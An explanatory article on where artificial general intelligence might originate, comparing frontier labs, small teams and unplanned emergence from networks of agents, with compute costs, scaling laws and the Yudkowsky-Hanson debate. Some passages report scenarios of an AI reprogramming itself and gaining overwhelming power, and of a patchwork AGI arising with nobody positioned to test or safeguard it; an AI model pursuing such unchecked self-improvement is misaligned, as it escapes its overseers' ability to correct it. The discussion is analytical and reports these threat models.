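# Where artificial general intelligence is most likely to originate: large AI laboratories, small teams or unplanned emergence

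## What it means to ask where AGI would come from

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is an AI system able to do the range of cognitive tasks that people can do, such as following an argument, planning a project or learning an unfamiliar subject. Several of the largest AI companies openly pursue it. Where AGI would come from is a separate question from when it would arrive, and there are three main answers. The most common is that a large, well-funded laboratory would build it on purpose, using enormous amounts of computing power. The second is that a small team would build it with a much more efficient method. The third is that it would emerge from a network of less capable AI systems whose combined ability becomes general without anyone designing the network to do so.

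Where AGI comes from matters for safety. *Distributional AGI Safety* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) points out that if one institution builds the first AGI, it can test the system, correct it and add safeguards before anyone else uses it. Most existing safety methods assume this case. If AGI arises without a builder, nobody has the chance to take these steps before it is in use.

### Models, training runs and computing power

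An AI model is a computer program that turns an input, such as a question, into an output, such as an answer. Today's leading models are neural networks, which consist of layers of simple calculating units with connections of varying strength between them. A training run, rather than a programmer, sets these strengths, which are called weights. In the first stage of training, the developer feeds the model billions or trillions of examples of text, pictures or sound, and an algorithm adjusts the weights whenever the model makes a mistake. In the second stage, the developer trains the model further on chosen examples, or rewards it for good outputs and penalises it for bad ones. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) states that the first stage takes weeks or months and requires tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, and that developing a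 leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars.

Inference means running a trained model to get answers or actions from it. It has become more important since 2025 because developers now get much of their improvement by letting models work through intermediate steps before they answer, and each step adds computation.

Compute is the computing power used to train, test and run models. The size of a training run is measured in FLOP, the number of arithmetic operations it performs. As of mid-2026, the largest known run in the records of Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the industry, was xAI's Grok 4, at about 5×10²⁶ FLOP. The first model that Epoch AI estimated at more than 10²⁶ FLOP was Grok-3, in February 2025, and it extrapolated that there would be about 30 such models by the start of 2027.

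A stock of chips needs a different unit, since some chips are much faster than others. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* uses the H100-equivalent, the capacity of one Nvidia H100, which was the most widely used AI chip in 2023 and 2024. A chip's value in this unit is its peak number of 8-bit operations per second divided by the H100's, which is 1,979 trillion. Google's TPUv7 counts as about 2.3 H100-equivalents. At peak speed, a single H100 would need roughly 8,000 years to perform 5×10²⁶ operations, and 100,000 of them would need about a month. Chips run below their peak speed in practice, so the actual times are longer, but the calculation shows why people connect the largest runs with very large companies.

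An open-weight model has weights that anyone can download and run, so a team can build on a model it could never afford to train. An agent is an AI model that works on a task over many steps, using tools such as a web browser, a memory or a program for running code. Agents can also pass work to each other.

### Competing definitions of AGI

OpenAI's 2018 charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work", a standard that draws its tasks from the whole labour market. In *A Definition of AGI*, Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025) instead define it as AI that matches or exceeds the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. They divide human cognition into ten abilities, including reasoning, working memory and visual processing, weight each at 10%, and adapt the tests that psychologists use on people. GPT-4 (2023)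 scored 27% and GPT-5 (2025) scored 57%, with zero for storing new long-term memories. They stress that their definition concerns human-level AI, not "economy-level AI".

Other definitions require a different level of ability or restrict the system's form. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a study of what might follow AGI, requires only median human performance on most cognitive tasks. An older question on the forecasting website Metaculus, *When will the first Artificial General Intelligence system be devised*, was stricter. It required a "single unified software system" that could pass a Turing test, score well on a school mathematics exam and a test of common-sense language understanding, and learn a difficult Atari game. It expressly excluded a set of specialised sub-systems cobbled together for the purpose.

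The difference affects who would be credited with creating AGI. Tomašev and colleagues give the example of a financial analysis report produced by four agents. One agent runs the job and writes up the results, while the others search for market news and company filings, extract the revenue and income figures, and analyse the trends in code. None of the four could have produced the report alone. If arrangements like this came to handle most paid work, using agents that belonged to many different firms and found each other on an open market, AGI would arguably have arrived under OpenAI's wording. That wording allows for multiple autonomous systems that together outperform people at most economically valuable work, so AGI could arrive without a single creator. It would not have arrived under Metaculus' wording, because the parts would be specialised and separate. Each agent would also fall short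 if assessed individually on the tests of Hendrycks and colleagues. Under these stricter definitions, the first AGI would come from whoever first put all the abilities into one system, which favours a laboratory with the means to train it.

The distinction between one system and many is not always clear. Bengio and colleagues note that ChatGPT already combines several models of different sizes behind one chat window. If a laboratory connected a hundred specialist systems under a single product name, the Metaculus judges would have to decide whether the result was "unified", which the question defines as integrated enough to explain its own reasoning.

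More evidence about what AI can do will probably not settle what counts as AGI. In 2023 a research team reported "sparks" of general intelligence in an early frontier model. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) reports that critics largely agreed with the team about what the model did but disagreed about whether it counted as general intelligence. Companies can also have a financial stake in the definition. Fletcher and Khan (2026), in *Pathways to AGI*, discuss leaked documents in which Microsoft and OpenAI tied the declaration of AGI to $100 billion in profits, and they observe that such a threshold may reward postponement. They also cite Elon Musk's claim, in litigation against OpenAI, that GPT-4 was already a form of AGI. If Musk is right, AGI had already originated in a large laboratory by 2023.

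### Three accounts of the origin

A frontier lab is an organisation that trains models at or near the best level yet reached, such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind. In its charter, OpenAI undertakes to try to build AGI directly and expects to need substantial resources. The reasoning is that models have become more capable as compute has increased, and the few organisations that can afford compute on this scale will therefore reach AGI first. heise online's *OpenAI redefines its mission* (2026) describes later principles from OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, that focus less on a future AGI and more on present concerns. Genewein and colleagues, however, describe human-level AGI as a concrete target for the next decade among the largest AI organisations.

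The case for a small team rests on algorithmic efficiency, meaning how little compute a method needs to reach a given level of ability. Genewein and colleagues cite estimates that the compute needed for a fixed level of performance has fallen about threefold a year, and perhaps sixfold for recent models. At the threefold rate, the requirement would fall by a factor of more than 240 in five years. But large labs benefit from the same savings, and most of the gains so far have come from many small improvements added together, which gives an outsider no particular advantage. A small team would need a single large improvement, a way of learning that needs so much less compute than the present one that a lead in hardware stops mattering. It would also have to exploit that improvement before the labs copied it.

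Spontaneous emergence is the appearance of general intelligence in a system that nobody designed to have it. The most developed version of this idea is patchwork AGI, in which a network of specialised agents has a general ability that no single agent has. Tomašev and colleagues call this kind of AGI a "state of affairs" and allow that it might have no clear moment of arrival and that people might not recognise it at once. They trace the idea to Drexler, who argued in 2019 that superintelligent abilities were more likely to come from many coordinated, limited AI services than from one agent. An AGI that a company deliberately assembles from modules would not count as spontaneous emergence, because it would have a designer.

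The accounts can overlap. A small team might find the method and then need a frontier lab's data centre to show what it can do. The agents in a patchwork could easily run on models that frontier labs trained.

### Four senses of "originate"

Some of the disagreement comes from the word "originate", which can refer to who had the key idea, who trained the system, who owned the hardware, or whether anyone intended the result. Suppose OpenAI trains a model that everybody accepts as AGI. OpenAI would have intended the result and done the training, but the design might well be the transformer, the type of neural network behind most leading models, which researchers mainly at Google published in 2017. The chips would belong to other companies. According to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026), cloud partners own virtually all the compute that OpenAI and Anthropic use; OpenAI's main suppliers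 in 2026 were Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave.

The rival accounts disagree with the usual one on only some of these questions. The case for a small team is mainly about where the idea would come from, and a small team could supply the idea even if a frontier lab trained the first AGI. The patchwork account differs on intention. Some organisation would have trained each agent and some company would own each data centre, but nobody would have planned the general ability.

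Two organisations can each be said to have trained the same system. In distillation, a developer trains a "student" model on the outputs of a stronger "teacher", so part of the student's ability can come from another organisation that did not take part in its training run. Similarly, when a small team adapts an open-weight model, most of the work has already been done by the organisation that designed and paid for the original training run.

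A lab can build AGI on purpose and still be surprised by what a training run yields. Developers choose the data, the size of the model and the objective, but training determines the weights and, with them, the model's abilities. Bengio and colleagues use "emergent capabilities" for abilities that appear unexpectedly in training and that a developer could hardly have foreseen even with full knowledge of the training setup. A lab that set out to build AGI and found it this way would be surprised by the timing or by how far the abilities extended, but it would have been looking for them and would hold the weights, so it could test the model immediately. A more unusual case would be a lab that trained a model only to write software and found it generally intelligent, because that lab would clearly have created AGI without intending to. If AGI arose from a patchwork of systems, there might be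 nobody in a position to notice the unexpected abilities.

### What can count as evidence

Nobody has observed an event that all sides agree was the origin of AGI, so the evidence is indirect. Arguments can show what follows from their premises, but those premises are often disputed, such as the claim that more compute will keep producing more ability. Measurements of compute show who could carry out the largest training runs, but not whether AGI requires one. The historical record shows who made earlier advances, although AGI might break the pattern. Researchers can also run experiments on parts of the problem, such as training one model on scattered computers or setting groups of agents to work together. They must then extrapolate from systems short of AGI to AGI itself.

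The difficulty of defining AGI also affects forecasts. Many expert surveys ask about "high-level machine intelligence", which *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) describes as systems able to carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical human. A network of agents could meet that standard but fail the older Metaculus one, so two groups of forecasters might give different answers even if they expect the same future.

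Outsiders can also see some kinds of AI development more easily than others. Epoch AI's counts of large models cover publicly announced models whose compute it can estimate, and Bengio and colleagues note how little the public knows about systems that companies use only internally. Large laboratories that sell products still leave more public evidence than a small team working in private, and the joint abilities of agents from fifty different firms would not appear in any single firm's test results. One would therefore expect some shortage of evidence for the small-team and unplanned-emergence accounts even if one of them were true.

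## The argument from scale, money and expertise

The case for a frontier lab combines a claim about how AI improves with a claim about who can afford to improve it. It has four premises:

1. The ability of AI models rises predictably with compute.
2. The compute that AGI requires will cost more than most actors can pay.
3. Using so much compute well takes rare know-how, which developers gain largely through costly experiments.
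4. Labs that already lead can use their own AI to do research, which helps them stay ahead.

The first AGI will therefore most likely come from one of these labs.

The argument also assumes that AGI will come from continuing the labs' current approach, so that the first AGI will need about as much compute as a frontier model. Nobody knows how much compute AGI needs. If it needed a thousandth of what the labs now use, many more actors could afford it, although the labs could still pay for more attempts than anyone else.

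### Scaling laws

A scaling law is a fitted formula that predicts a model's error from its size, its data and its compute. For the best-known one, Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained over 400 language models with between 70 million and 16 billion weights. They fed each model between 5 and 500 billion tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and fitted this formula to the results:

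L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

L is the loss, which measures how badly the model predicts the next token. N is the number of weights and D is the number of training tokens. The other letters are constants that the researchers estimated from the experiments. E is the loss that even a perfect predictor would have, because nobody can fully predict what a writer will put next. A/N^α is the extra loss from the model's limited size, and B/D^β is the extra loss from its limited training data.

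The compute for a training run, C, is roughly 6ND, so a developer with a fixed amount of compute has to choose between a larger model and more text. The loss is lowest when N is proportional to C^a and D is proportional to C^b, where a = β/(α+β) and b = α/(α+β). Hoffmann and colleagues estimated a and b in three ways and found that both were close to 0.5. A developer with 100 times as much compute should therefore train a model about 10 times larger on about 10 times as much text. To test this, they trained Chinchilla with the same compute as an earlier model, Gopher. Chinchilla had a quarter as many weights and was trained on more than four times as much text, and it did better on a wide range of tasks.

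With the best N and D for a given amount of compute, the avoidable part of the loss, everything above E, is proportional to C^(−αβ/(α+β)). If α and β are both 0.3, which is close to the fitted values, the exponent is −0.15. Ten times as much compute then removes about 29% of the avoidable loss, and halving it takes about 100 times as much. Improvement is steady, but each step costs far more than the one before, which favours whoever has the most money.

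There are two reasons to be careful about extending this to AGI. First, the formula becomes less accurate the further it is extrapolated. *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026) fitted it to smaller runs and used it to predict larger ones, and the predictions got worse as the gap in compute widened. Second, loss is not the same as ability. Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, distinguish a model's performance, such as its loss, from its capabilities, such as solving programming problems. Performance improves continuously, but capabilities may appear abruptly and are harder to predict. No scaling law gives the loss at which a model becomes generally intelligent. The word "predictably" in the first premise is therefore accurate for loss but only roughly right for ability.

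### What labs scale now

Developers no longer follow the Chinchilla recipe closely. It gives the lowest loss for a given training budget but leaves out the cost of running the model afterwards. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) explains that many developers now train on far more than the recipe's roughly 20 tokens per weight, because a small model with extra training is cheaper to run.

Reinforcement learning, the part of training that rewards a model for good outputs, has further changed how developers use compute. Much of its compute goes into generating the model's attempts at tasks such as maths problems or programming jobs. The Chinchilla formula does not cover this compute or the additional compute that developers use for longer reasoning at inference.

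As a result, the size of the training run is a less reliable guide to a model's ability than it used to be. OpenAI increased training compute about 100 times with each whole-numbered generation of GPT until GPT-5, which used less than its predecessor, GPT-4.5. Epoch AI expected growth in training compute to resume, partly because companies had kept building data centres. The first premise still holds if "compute" includes what a lab uses for reinforcement learning and for running its models, since the labs with the most chips have an advantage in both.

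### The cost of a large run

A training run of 10²⁷ FLOP would be about twice the size of Grok 4's. An H100 has a peak speed of 9.89×10¹⁴ operations per second at the 16-bit precision common in training. Chips spend some of their time waiting for data, so we can assume that each one sustains 4×10¹⁴, about 40% of the peak.

- The run takes 10²⁷ ÷ (4×10¹⁴) = 2.5×10¹² chip-seconds, which is about 694 million chip-hours.
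- To finish in 100 days, or 2,400 hours, the developer needs about 290,000 chips.
- At $2 per chip-hour, the run costs about $1.4 billion.

The answer depends heavily on the assumptions. In *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, Denain and Wu (2026) use the same method to estimate Chinese developers' costs. They assume that chips reach 15% to 35% of their peak speed in the main stage of training and rent for $1.50 to $3 an hour. With those figures, the run would cost $1.2 billion to $5.6 billion. Their utilisation figures are low partly because they assume H800 chips, which match the H100's peak speed but move data more slowly.

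The leading companies can afford many runs of this size. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), OpenAI has committed to spending about $50 billion on compute in 2026, enough for about 35 runs at $1.4 billion each. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* estimates that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026. *Google DeepMind chief says AI models are now helping build better AI* (Mathur, 2026) reports that Alphabet, Google's parent company, expects to spend around $205 billion on AI infrastructure and related projects in 2026. A smaller developer could not afford even one run. MiniMax, a Chinese company that sells its own models, spent $141 million on all its research compute over a year, about a tenth of the cost of the run.

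Owning the hardware requires much more money up front than renting it. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* puts the initial cost of a typical one-gigawatt AI data centre at $38 billion. Renting avoids this cost, but only if somebody has hundreds of thousands of suitable chips available.

Universities and small start-ups cannot afford these sums, but several governments and many large companies outside the present group of labs could find $1.4 billion. xAI was founded only in 2023, and by mid-2026 it had carried out the largest known training run. The second premise therefore counts strongly against a small team but only weakly against a newcomer with rich backers, which would become a frontier lab by spending the money.

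### Experiments and know-how

The training run that produces a released model is only a small part of a lab's spending on research and development. Denain and Wu combined company disclosures and reported figures with their own estimates of training costs for three developers.

| Developer | Period of spending | R&D compute spending | Share spent on final training runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% |
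| Z.ai | mid-2024 to mid-2025 | $216 million | 12.3% |
| MiniMax | late 2024 to late 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% |

The remaining 77% to 90% paid for trials at various sizes, synthetic training data, basic research and models the companies never released. Chips sit idle more often during experiments, so final runs probably account for a larger share of computation than of spending. If a lab spent a tenth of its research compute budget on final runs, as OpenAI did, a $1.4 billion final run would imply a total research compute budget of about $14 billion.

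This spending supports the third premise but also reveals a weakness in it. If most of the money goes to finding out what works, a competitor that learns the answer can avoid much of the expense. Denain and Wu reasoned that companies behind the frontier should therefore devote a larger share of their compute to final runs. MiniMax fits that prediction but Z.ai does not, and three companies are too few to show whether it holds. Copying also only helps a follower catch up, and the follower would have to do more than copy to reach AGI first.

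The final run also requires specialist engineering. In 2017, researchers trained the original transformer on 8 chips in 12 hours. Meta trained Llama 3.1 405B, released in 2024, on around 16,000 chips over about two months. Epoch AI's *Data Movement Bottlenecks to Large-Scale Model Training* describes how engineers can divide such a job by giving different chips different pieces of text, different layers of the network or different parts of the same layer. Large runs combine these methods. Falcon-180B's developers, for example, divided the text 64 ways, the layers 8 ways and the calculations within each layer 8 ways, using 64 × 8 × 8 = 4,096 chips.

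The chips have to exchange results constantly, and the traffic grows as engineers divide the work more finely. Epoch AI calculated that, with the methods and hardware of the time, a three-month run would become inefficient beyond about 2×10²⁸ FLOP, 20 times the size of the run in the example, because moving the data would take longer than doing the arithmetic. Developers might raise this limit by processing more text between weight updates, but only if they know how much they can add before the extra text stops helping. Epoch AI suspects that the leading labs have worked this out and kept the results to themselves.

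Labs have become more secretive. Pilz and colleagues point out that OpenAI published details of the design, data and algorithms of GPT-2 in 2019 but almost none for GPT-4 in 2023. They think that such knowledge now spreads mainly when employees change companies. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) puts the pay of junior research scientists at OpenAI and Anthropic at around $350,000 a year, about twice what DeepSeek pays after adjusting for the cost of living. Know-how is a weaker barrier than hardware because a rich newcomer can hire people who have it, though a small team may not be able to afford them.

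### AI that does AI research

The fourth premise describes a feedback loop. A lab with a strong model can have it write code, run experiments and look for better training methods, and the resulting model can then do more of the same work. Pilz and colleagues suggested in 2023 that companies with more compute could run more automated researchers, and so improve their methods and hardware faster than their competitors.

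The evidence from Google DeepMind is mixed. In October 2026 it reported no significant speed-up in its own AI progress, although AI wrote most of its production code. According to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet...* (2026), the lab's internal capability index had risen at a steady rate, and about 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute. One new model, Gemini 4 Argon, scored above the trend, but Google DeepMind attributed this to more compute and organisational investment.

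Its chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, gave a different impression the following month. The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026) reports that he called recursive self-improvement a major factor in the lab's growing capabilities. Here the term meant AI systems helping scientists to design, train and debug their successors, not an AI redesigning itself without help. unwire.hk's *AI 自我改進帶動 Gemini 能力躍升 Google DeepMind 主管稱仍須保留人類監督* (2026) points out that he gave no measurement of the effect.

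Both statements may be true. Research tends to get harder as the easy improvements run out, so AI assistance could contribute a great deal yet only keep progress at its previous rate. Kavukcuoglu may also have had newer models in mind, since Google released Gemini 4 Neon in November. The October report is still the better evidence, because it gives measurements, and the head of a lab in close competition with OpenAI and Anthropic has reasons to sound confident.

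Even a large speed-up would favour the leading labs only if outsiders could not get the same help. Anyone can pay to use a lab's commercial models, so the lab's advantage comes from its unreleased models and from having enough chips to run many copies at once. In April 2026 Epoch AI judged the gains from AI research assistance to be perhaps noticeable but not decisive, and expected them to grow over the next few years. That growth could widen the gap between labs even if the gap in compute stays the same. Without it, the case for the frontier labs would still have its other three premises.

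### The objection from falling costs

The price of a given level of AI ability falls so fast that a high cost today may not exclude anyone for long. Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, calculated the cheapest way to reach particular scores on five benchmarks of mathematics, science and games of skill. The cost fell about 13-fold a year. In January 2025, OpenAI's o3 model could score 75% on a multiple-choice exam in PhD-level science for about $0.30 a question. Less than 18 months later, the company's GPT-5.6 Luna did as well for $0.0004 a question.

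These figures measure the cost of running a finished model, not the cost of training one, which matters more for who could build AGI. Some of the fall may also come from pricing. Roodman and Bye found that the cost drops fastest just after a model first reaches a given score, possibly because companies can briefly charge a premium.

Training costs have fallen quickly too. Pilz and colleagues report that training a model to classify images from a standard collection with 93% accuracy cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021. If training methods become three times as efficient every year, and the computing power that a dollar buys doubles every two years, a developer could match the $1.4 billion run after five years for about $1 million, which a university department could afford.

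Pilz and colleagues reply to this kind of reasoning by separating two effects of greater efficiency. The access effect is that a given level of performance gets cheaper, so more actors can reach it. The performance effect is that a given budget buys better performance. In their model, performance is a function of investment, p = f(i), and f rises over time for every value of i. At any given time, an actor that invests more gets better performance. If a new ability requires performance above some threshold, the largest investor reaches it first, then medium-sized companies, and finally individuals.

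The falling costs that would bring the $1.4 billion run down to $1 million in five years would also benefit a lab that still had $1.4 billion to spend. Its money would then buy the equivalent of a run almost 1,400 times larger. The university could reproduce what the lab had done five years earlier, but it would still be five years behind. *The Price of Progress* (2025) found a similar pattern in the cost of using models. The price of a given score fell rapidly, but the cost of running benchmark tests stayed flat or rose because newer models were larger and reasoned for longer.

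The basic model assumes that every actor's spending stays constant, that all of them benefit equally from better methods, and that each can use only the models it trains. Pilz and colleagues then relax these assumptions. In practice, the largest companies have raised their spending faster than others and keep some of their discoveries secret, and both extend their lead. Releasing model weights narrows that lead by giving small actors a head start.

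Their model also allows for performance ceilings. Programs that recognise handwritten digits passed 99% accuracy in the early 2000s, and after that the leaders had almost no room to improve while others caught up. Such a ceiling would spread AGI more widely once it existed, but it would do little to change who reached it first, since the leaders would normally hit the ceiling before anyone else.

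Diminishing returns are a more serious problem for the labs. On the scaling figures above, ten times as much compute removes less than a third of the avoidable loss, so a rival with a moderately better method could cancel much of a lab's advantage. The reply from Pilz and colleagues works when everyone uses roughly the same methods. A team with a much better method would get more from each dollar than the labs, and it could pass the threshold first on a smaller budget. Epoch AI concluded that labs with a tenth of the leaders' compute probably could not make up the difference through new ideas, copying and training on the outputs of stronger models. It did not rule this out, especially if there were a large algorithmic breakthrough.

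### The objection that the originator is an ecosystem

A lab cannot build AGI alone. It needs investors to fund it, chipmakers and cloud companies to supply its compute, and customers to justify the expense. On this view, AGI would be the product of all these organisations, so naming a single lab as the originator is misleading.

Critics usually direct this objection at *AI 2027* (2025), a detailed scenario by Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues. In it, a fictional American company automates its AI research and improves its models at a rapidly increasing pace. The company gets money and compute about as fast as it needs them, its executives make most of the important decisions, and only the US government could stop it. Critics argue that a real company would have to keep persuading investors to put in more money and suppliers to build more capacity. They add that it would have to use much of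 its compute to serve paying customers, which would leave less for research and slow the feedback loop.

There is good evidence that large labs depend on suppliers. OpenAI and Anthropic rent most of their compute, and Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) describes a deal in which Anthropic agreed to rent chips from xAI, a competitor, for up to $15 billion a year. The deal covers all of the Colossus 1 data centre and part of a second site. Colossus 1 has the capacity of about 300,000 H100s, close to the number required for the 10²⁷ FLOP run. Serving users also takes a great deal of compute. In 2025, OpenAI split its compute roughly evenly between research and serving users.

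The claim that labs would struggle to earn enough money has held up less well. Epoch AI reports that Anthropic's annualised revenue rose from $9 billion to $30 billion in the first quarter of 2026, and that higher revenue let both Anthropic and OpenAI secure more compute. Serving customers takes chips away from research in the short term, but it helps pay for new data centres.

The objection is stronger against *AI 2027*'s depiction of the company as independent than against the claim that a lab would come first. Investors and chipmakers are necessary, but many of them supply several competing labs, so their contribution does not explain why one lab succeeds before another. The lab chooses the training method, carries out the run and decides how to test the result. Google depends less on outsiders than OpenAI or Anthropic does because it designs its own AI chips and owns many data centres,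 though it still answers to shareholders. An outside company could affect which lab comes first, for example by supplying scarce chips to one rather than another, but a frontier lab would still be the organisation that trained the first AGI.

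## The argument for a small team with little computing power

A minority of researchers think present methods are so inefficient that a group with a much better one could build AGI on hardware an individual can buy. *Foom & Doom 1* (Byrnes, 2025) gives the fullest recent version of this argument. Steven Byrnes, a physicist by training, works on AI safety and the algorithms of the brain. He estimates that over 95% of people in AI safety and governance disagree with him and expect language models to develop smoothly into superintelligence, meaning AI much better than people at essentially all mental work.

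### Byrnes's argument

The human cortex, the folded outer part of the brain, consists of about 100 million repeating units with a broadly similar structure. Byrnes regards it as more or less a single learning algorithm that starts in a random state and learns from experience. People invented farming, science and rockets with the same brain design, although evolution had not prepared them for any of these. The instructions for building a brain also fit into a fairly small genome. Byrnes concludes that there is a "simple(ish) core of intelligence" that nobody has yet discovered.

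He thinks today's language models lack this core. People can found a company and grow it to $1 billion a year in revenue without help from any other kind of intelligence, and in 2025 he judged AI nowhere near able to do the same. He attributes the models' abilities almost entirely to imitating human text, which gets results quickly but is much less useful at the limits of human knowledge. Children depend less on imitation. Deaf children in Nicaragua who had no grammatical language to copy created one, which a language model trained without any grammatical text would not do.

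Byrnes guesses that the right method could train a human-level AGI from scratch on roughly one gaming chip. He expects training to take at most about 2×10²² FLOP, a thousandth of the roughly 2×10²⁵ FLOP used for GPT-4. In practice, he expects researchers to use something like ten H100s for a couple of weeks.

Byrnes estimates that it would then take only 0 to 30 person-years of work to get from an unimpressive prototype to superintelligence, whereas the *AI 2027* scenario has millions. He reasons that a system that does not imitate people has to build up to human understanding from nothing, so most of the difficulties come before it does anything impressive. He compares it to AlphaZero, which learned Go by playing against itself. Reaching the level of a skilled human took a lot of work, but going well beyond it took little more. He estimates that going from obscurity to superintelligence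 would take at most two years, and might happen within a single training run.

If all this is right, tens of thousands of actors around the world could train such a system once they knew the method. Byrnes thinks the method will probably come from researchers who experiment with small models and publish their results, and he guesses that it is 5 to 25 years away.

The brain shows that an efficient general learner is possible, but not that its design is easy to find or that its parts are useless until they are all in place. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher commenting on *Foom & Doom 1*, pointed out that a 30-page guide could explain the core of a modern language model, yet the field needed many years to develop such models. Another commenter argued that evolution improves brains by small steps, each useful in itself, so researchers who copied the brain would probably also get a series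 of gradually better systems. Byrnes answered that the early systems would do nothing that language models could not already do, so they would attract little attention.

### The debate between Yudkowsky and Hanson

The idea is older than modern language models. In the *Hanson-Yudkowsky Jane Street Debate 2011*, Robin Hanson and Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argued about whether a tiny project could overtake the rest of the world. Yudkowsky described a "brain in a box in a basement" scenario, in which a small programming team combines a few deep insights of its own with published research and builds an AI clever enough to reprogram itself. The AI then improves very quickly. Byrnes expects a similar jump but thinks it could happen without self-improvement.

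Yudkowsky guessed that AI needed about ten more major insights, certainly more than one but probably fewer than a hundred. He based this partly on a comparison of people with chimpanzees. Their lineages separated only about five million years ago and their brains have almost the same areas, so a fairly small change in design seems to have made people vastly more capable.

Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, attributed that difference to culture. Language let people accumulate discoveries and pass them on, which chimpanzees could do only very little. He thought a mind is powerful mainly because of how much it contains, and compared it to New York. A new city in the desert might have better-placed roads and subways, but few people would move there, because New York's strength lies in how many people it has and the many specific things they do.

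Research on innovation also made Hanson doubt the basement story. Most of the value of innovation comes from many small improvements by a wide variety of users and builders, and the rare large improvements usually depend on many small ones. Since intelligence covers nearly all mental tasks, he expected progress in AI to be spread across many organisations, with no single team far ahead. He put the chance that one hand-coded AI would suddenly go from nearly powerless to overwhelmingly powerful at less than 1%, while Yudkowsky put it at more than 10%.

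Later developments favour Hanson on some points. *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on Foom*, a review of their predictions, judged that Hanson had probably done a little better, partly because modern deep learning took off when researchers ran older methods on much more hardware. But Hanson admired Cyc, a project in which people entered knowledge by hand, whereas language models got theirs by training on text. Several readers disputed the review's scoring, and one noted that the transformer's key insight was very simple.

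Byrnes (2026), in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, examined how much of the progress in language models came from better algorithms. One of his examples is nanochat, a small model that matches GPT-2 on a set of reasoning and knowledge tests. Training GPT-2 cost about $43,000 in 2019, and training nanochat costs $73, about 600 times less. He suggests a rough breakdown:

- Cheaper hardware made training 6 times cheaper.
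- Better data made it 8 times cheaper.
- Better learning algorithms made it 5 times cheaper.
- Better use of the hardware made it 2.5 times cheaper.

Byrnes infers that researchers soon get close to the best that a given method can do. If so, a new method would not need years of small improvements before it worked well. He admits that this is weak evidence. His breakdown also supports Hanson's view, because hardware and data together account for a factor of 48, and the other two items for a factor of 12.5.

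### Estimating the compute from the brain

If a computer could learn as efficiently as a brain, the computation a brain does during a person's upbringing would give a rough idea of how much AGI needs. Brain cells communicate by sending electrical pulses, called spikes, across junctions called synapses. In a report, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith estimates that between 10¹³ and 10¹⁵ spikes cross synapses every second, and that a computer would need 1 to 100 FLOP to reproduce the effect of each one. Multiplying these gives 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ FLOP per second, and the middle of that range, counting in powers of ten, is 10¹⁵.

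Thirty years is about 9.5×10⁸ seconds, so a brain running at 10¹⁵ FLOP per second would perform about 10²⁴ FLOP by the age of 30. At the chip speed and $2 hourly price used in the earlier frontier example, a training run of that size would take about 694,000 chip-hours and cost $1.4 million. At roughly $3 an hour, the price implied by nanochat's training bill, it would cost $2.1 million.

| Brain's speed (FLOP per second) | FLOP in 30 years | Cost at $2 per chip-hour | Time on 100 H100s | Size relative to Grok 4's training run |
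|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10¹⁴ | 10²³ | $140,000 | 29 days | 1/5,000 |
| 10¹⁵ | 10²⁴ | $1.4 million | 9.5 months | 1/500 |
| 10¹⁶ | 10²⁵ | $14 million | 8 years | 1/50 |

A well-paid individual could pay for the run in the top row, and a small company could pay for the one in the middle row. At the upper end of Carlsmith's range, 10¹⁷ FLOP per second, the run would cost $140 million and be a fifth the size of Grok 4's. Jacob Cannell, an engineer who rejects the idea of a sudden jump, estimates 10²⁴ to 10²⁶ FLOP in *Contra Yudkowsky on Doom from Foom #2*. His figures are higher partly because chips move data slowly compared with how fast they calculate, while the brain stores and processes information in the same place.

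Byrnes prefers the low end. In *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI* (2023), he calls 10¹⁴ FLOP per second a very conservative upper bound on the computing power needed. He thinks that simulating neurons would be wasteful and that a program using the brain's learning method directly would need much less computation, just as a laptop can multiply two numbers with vastly less work than it would take to simulate every transistor in a pocket calculator multiplying them. The Nvidia RTX 4090, a gaming chip of the time, could perform 8.3×10¹³ FLOP per second. He gave a 75% chance that one gaming computer with this chip would be enough to run a human-level AGI at human speed.

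The claim that an AGI could be trained on one chip is much stronger than the claim that it could run on one. A chip that only matches the brain's speed would need 30 years to learn what a person learns in 30 years. Ten H100s, at the sustained speed assumed above, would be 40 times as fast as a brain running at 10¹⁴ FLOP per second, so they would need nine months. Byrnes expects training to take a couple of weeks. That would require the brain to perform fewer useful operations than his upper bound, or the AI to waste a smaller share of its training time than a child does, and he expects both.

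Memory could also be an obstacle. Byrnes first estimated that an adult brain stores at most about 10 gigabytes of information. He later became more comfortable with a limit of 100 gigabytes, after a reader reminded him of people with extraordinary memories, such as Kim Peek, who reportedly memorised thousands of books. A gaming chip cannot hold 100 gigabytes. According to Byrnes, Cannell thinks training an AGI would take about 1,000 chips because of memory, even if one chip could do the arithmetic.

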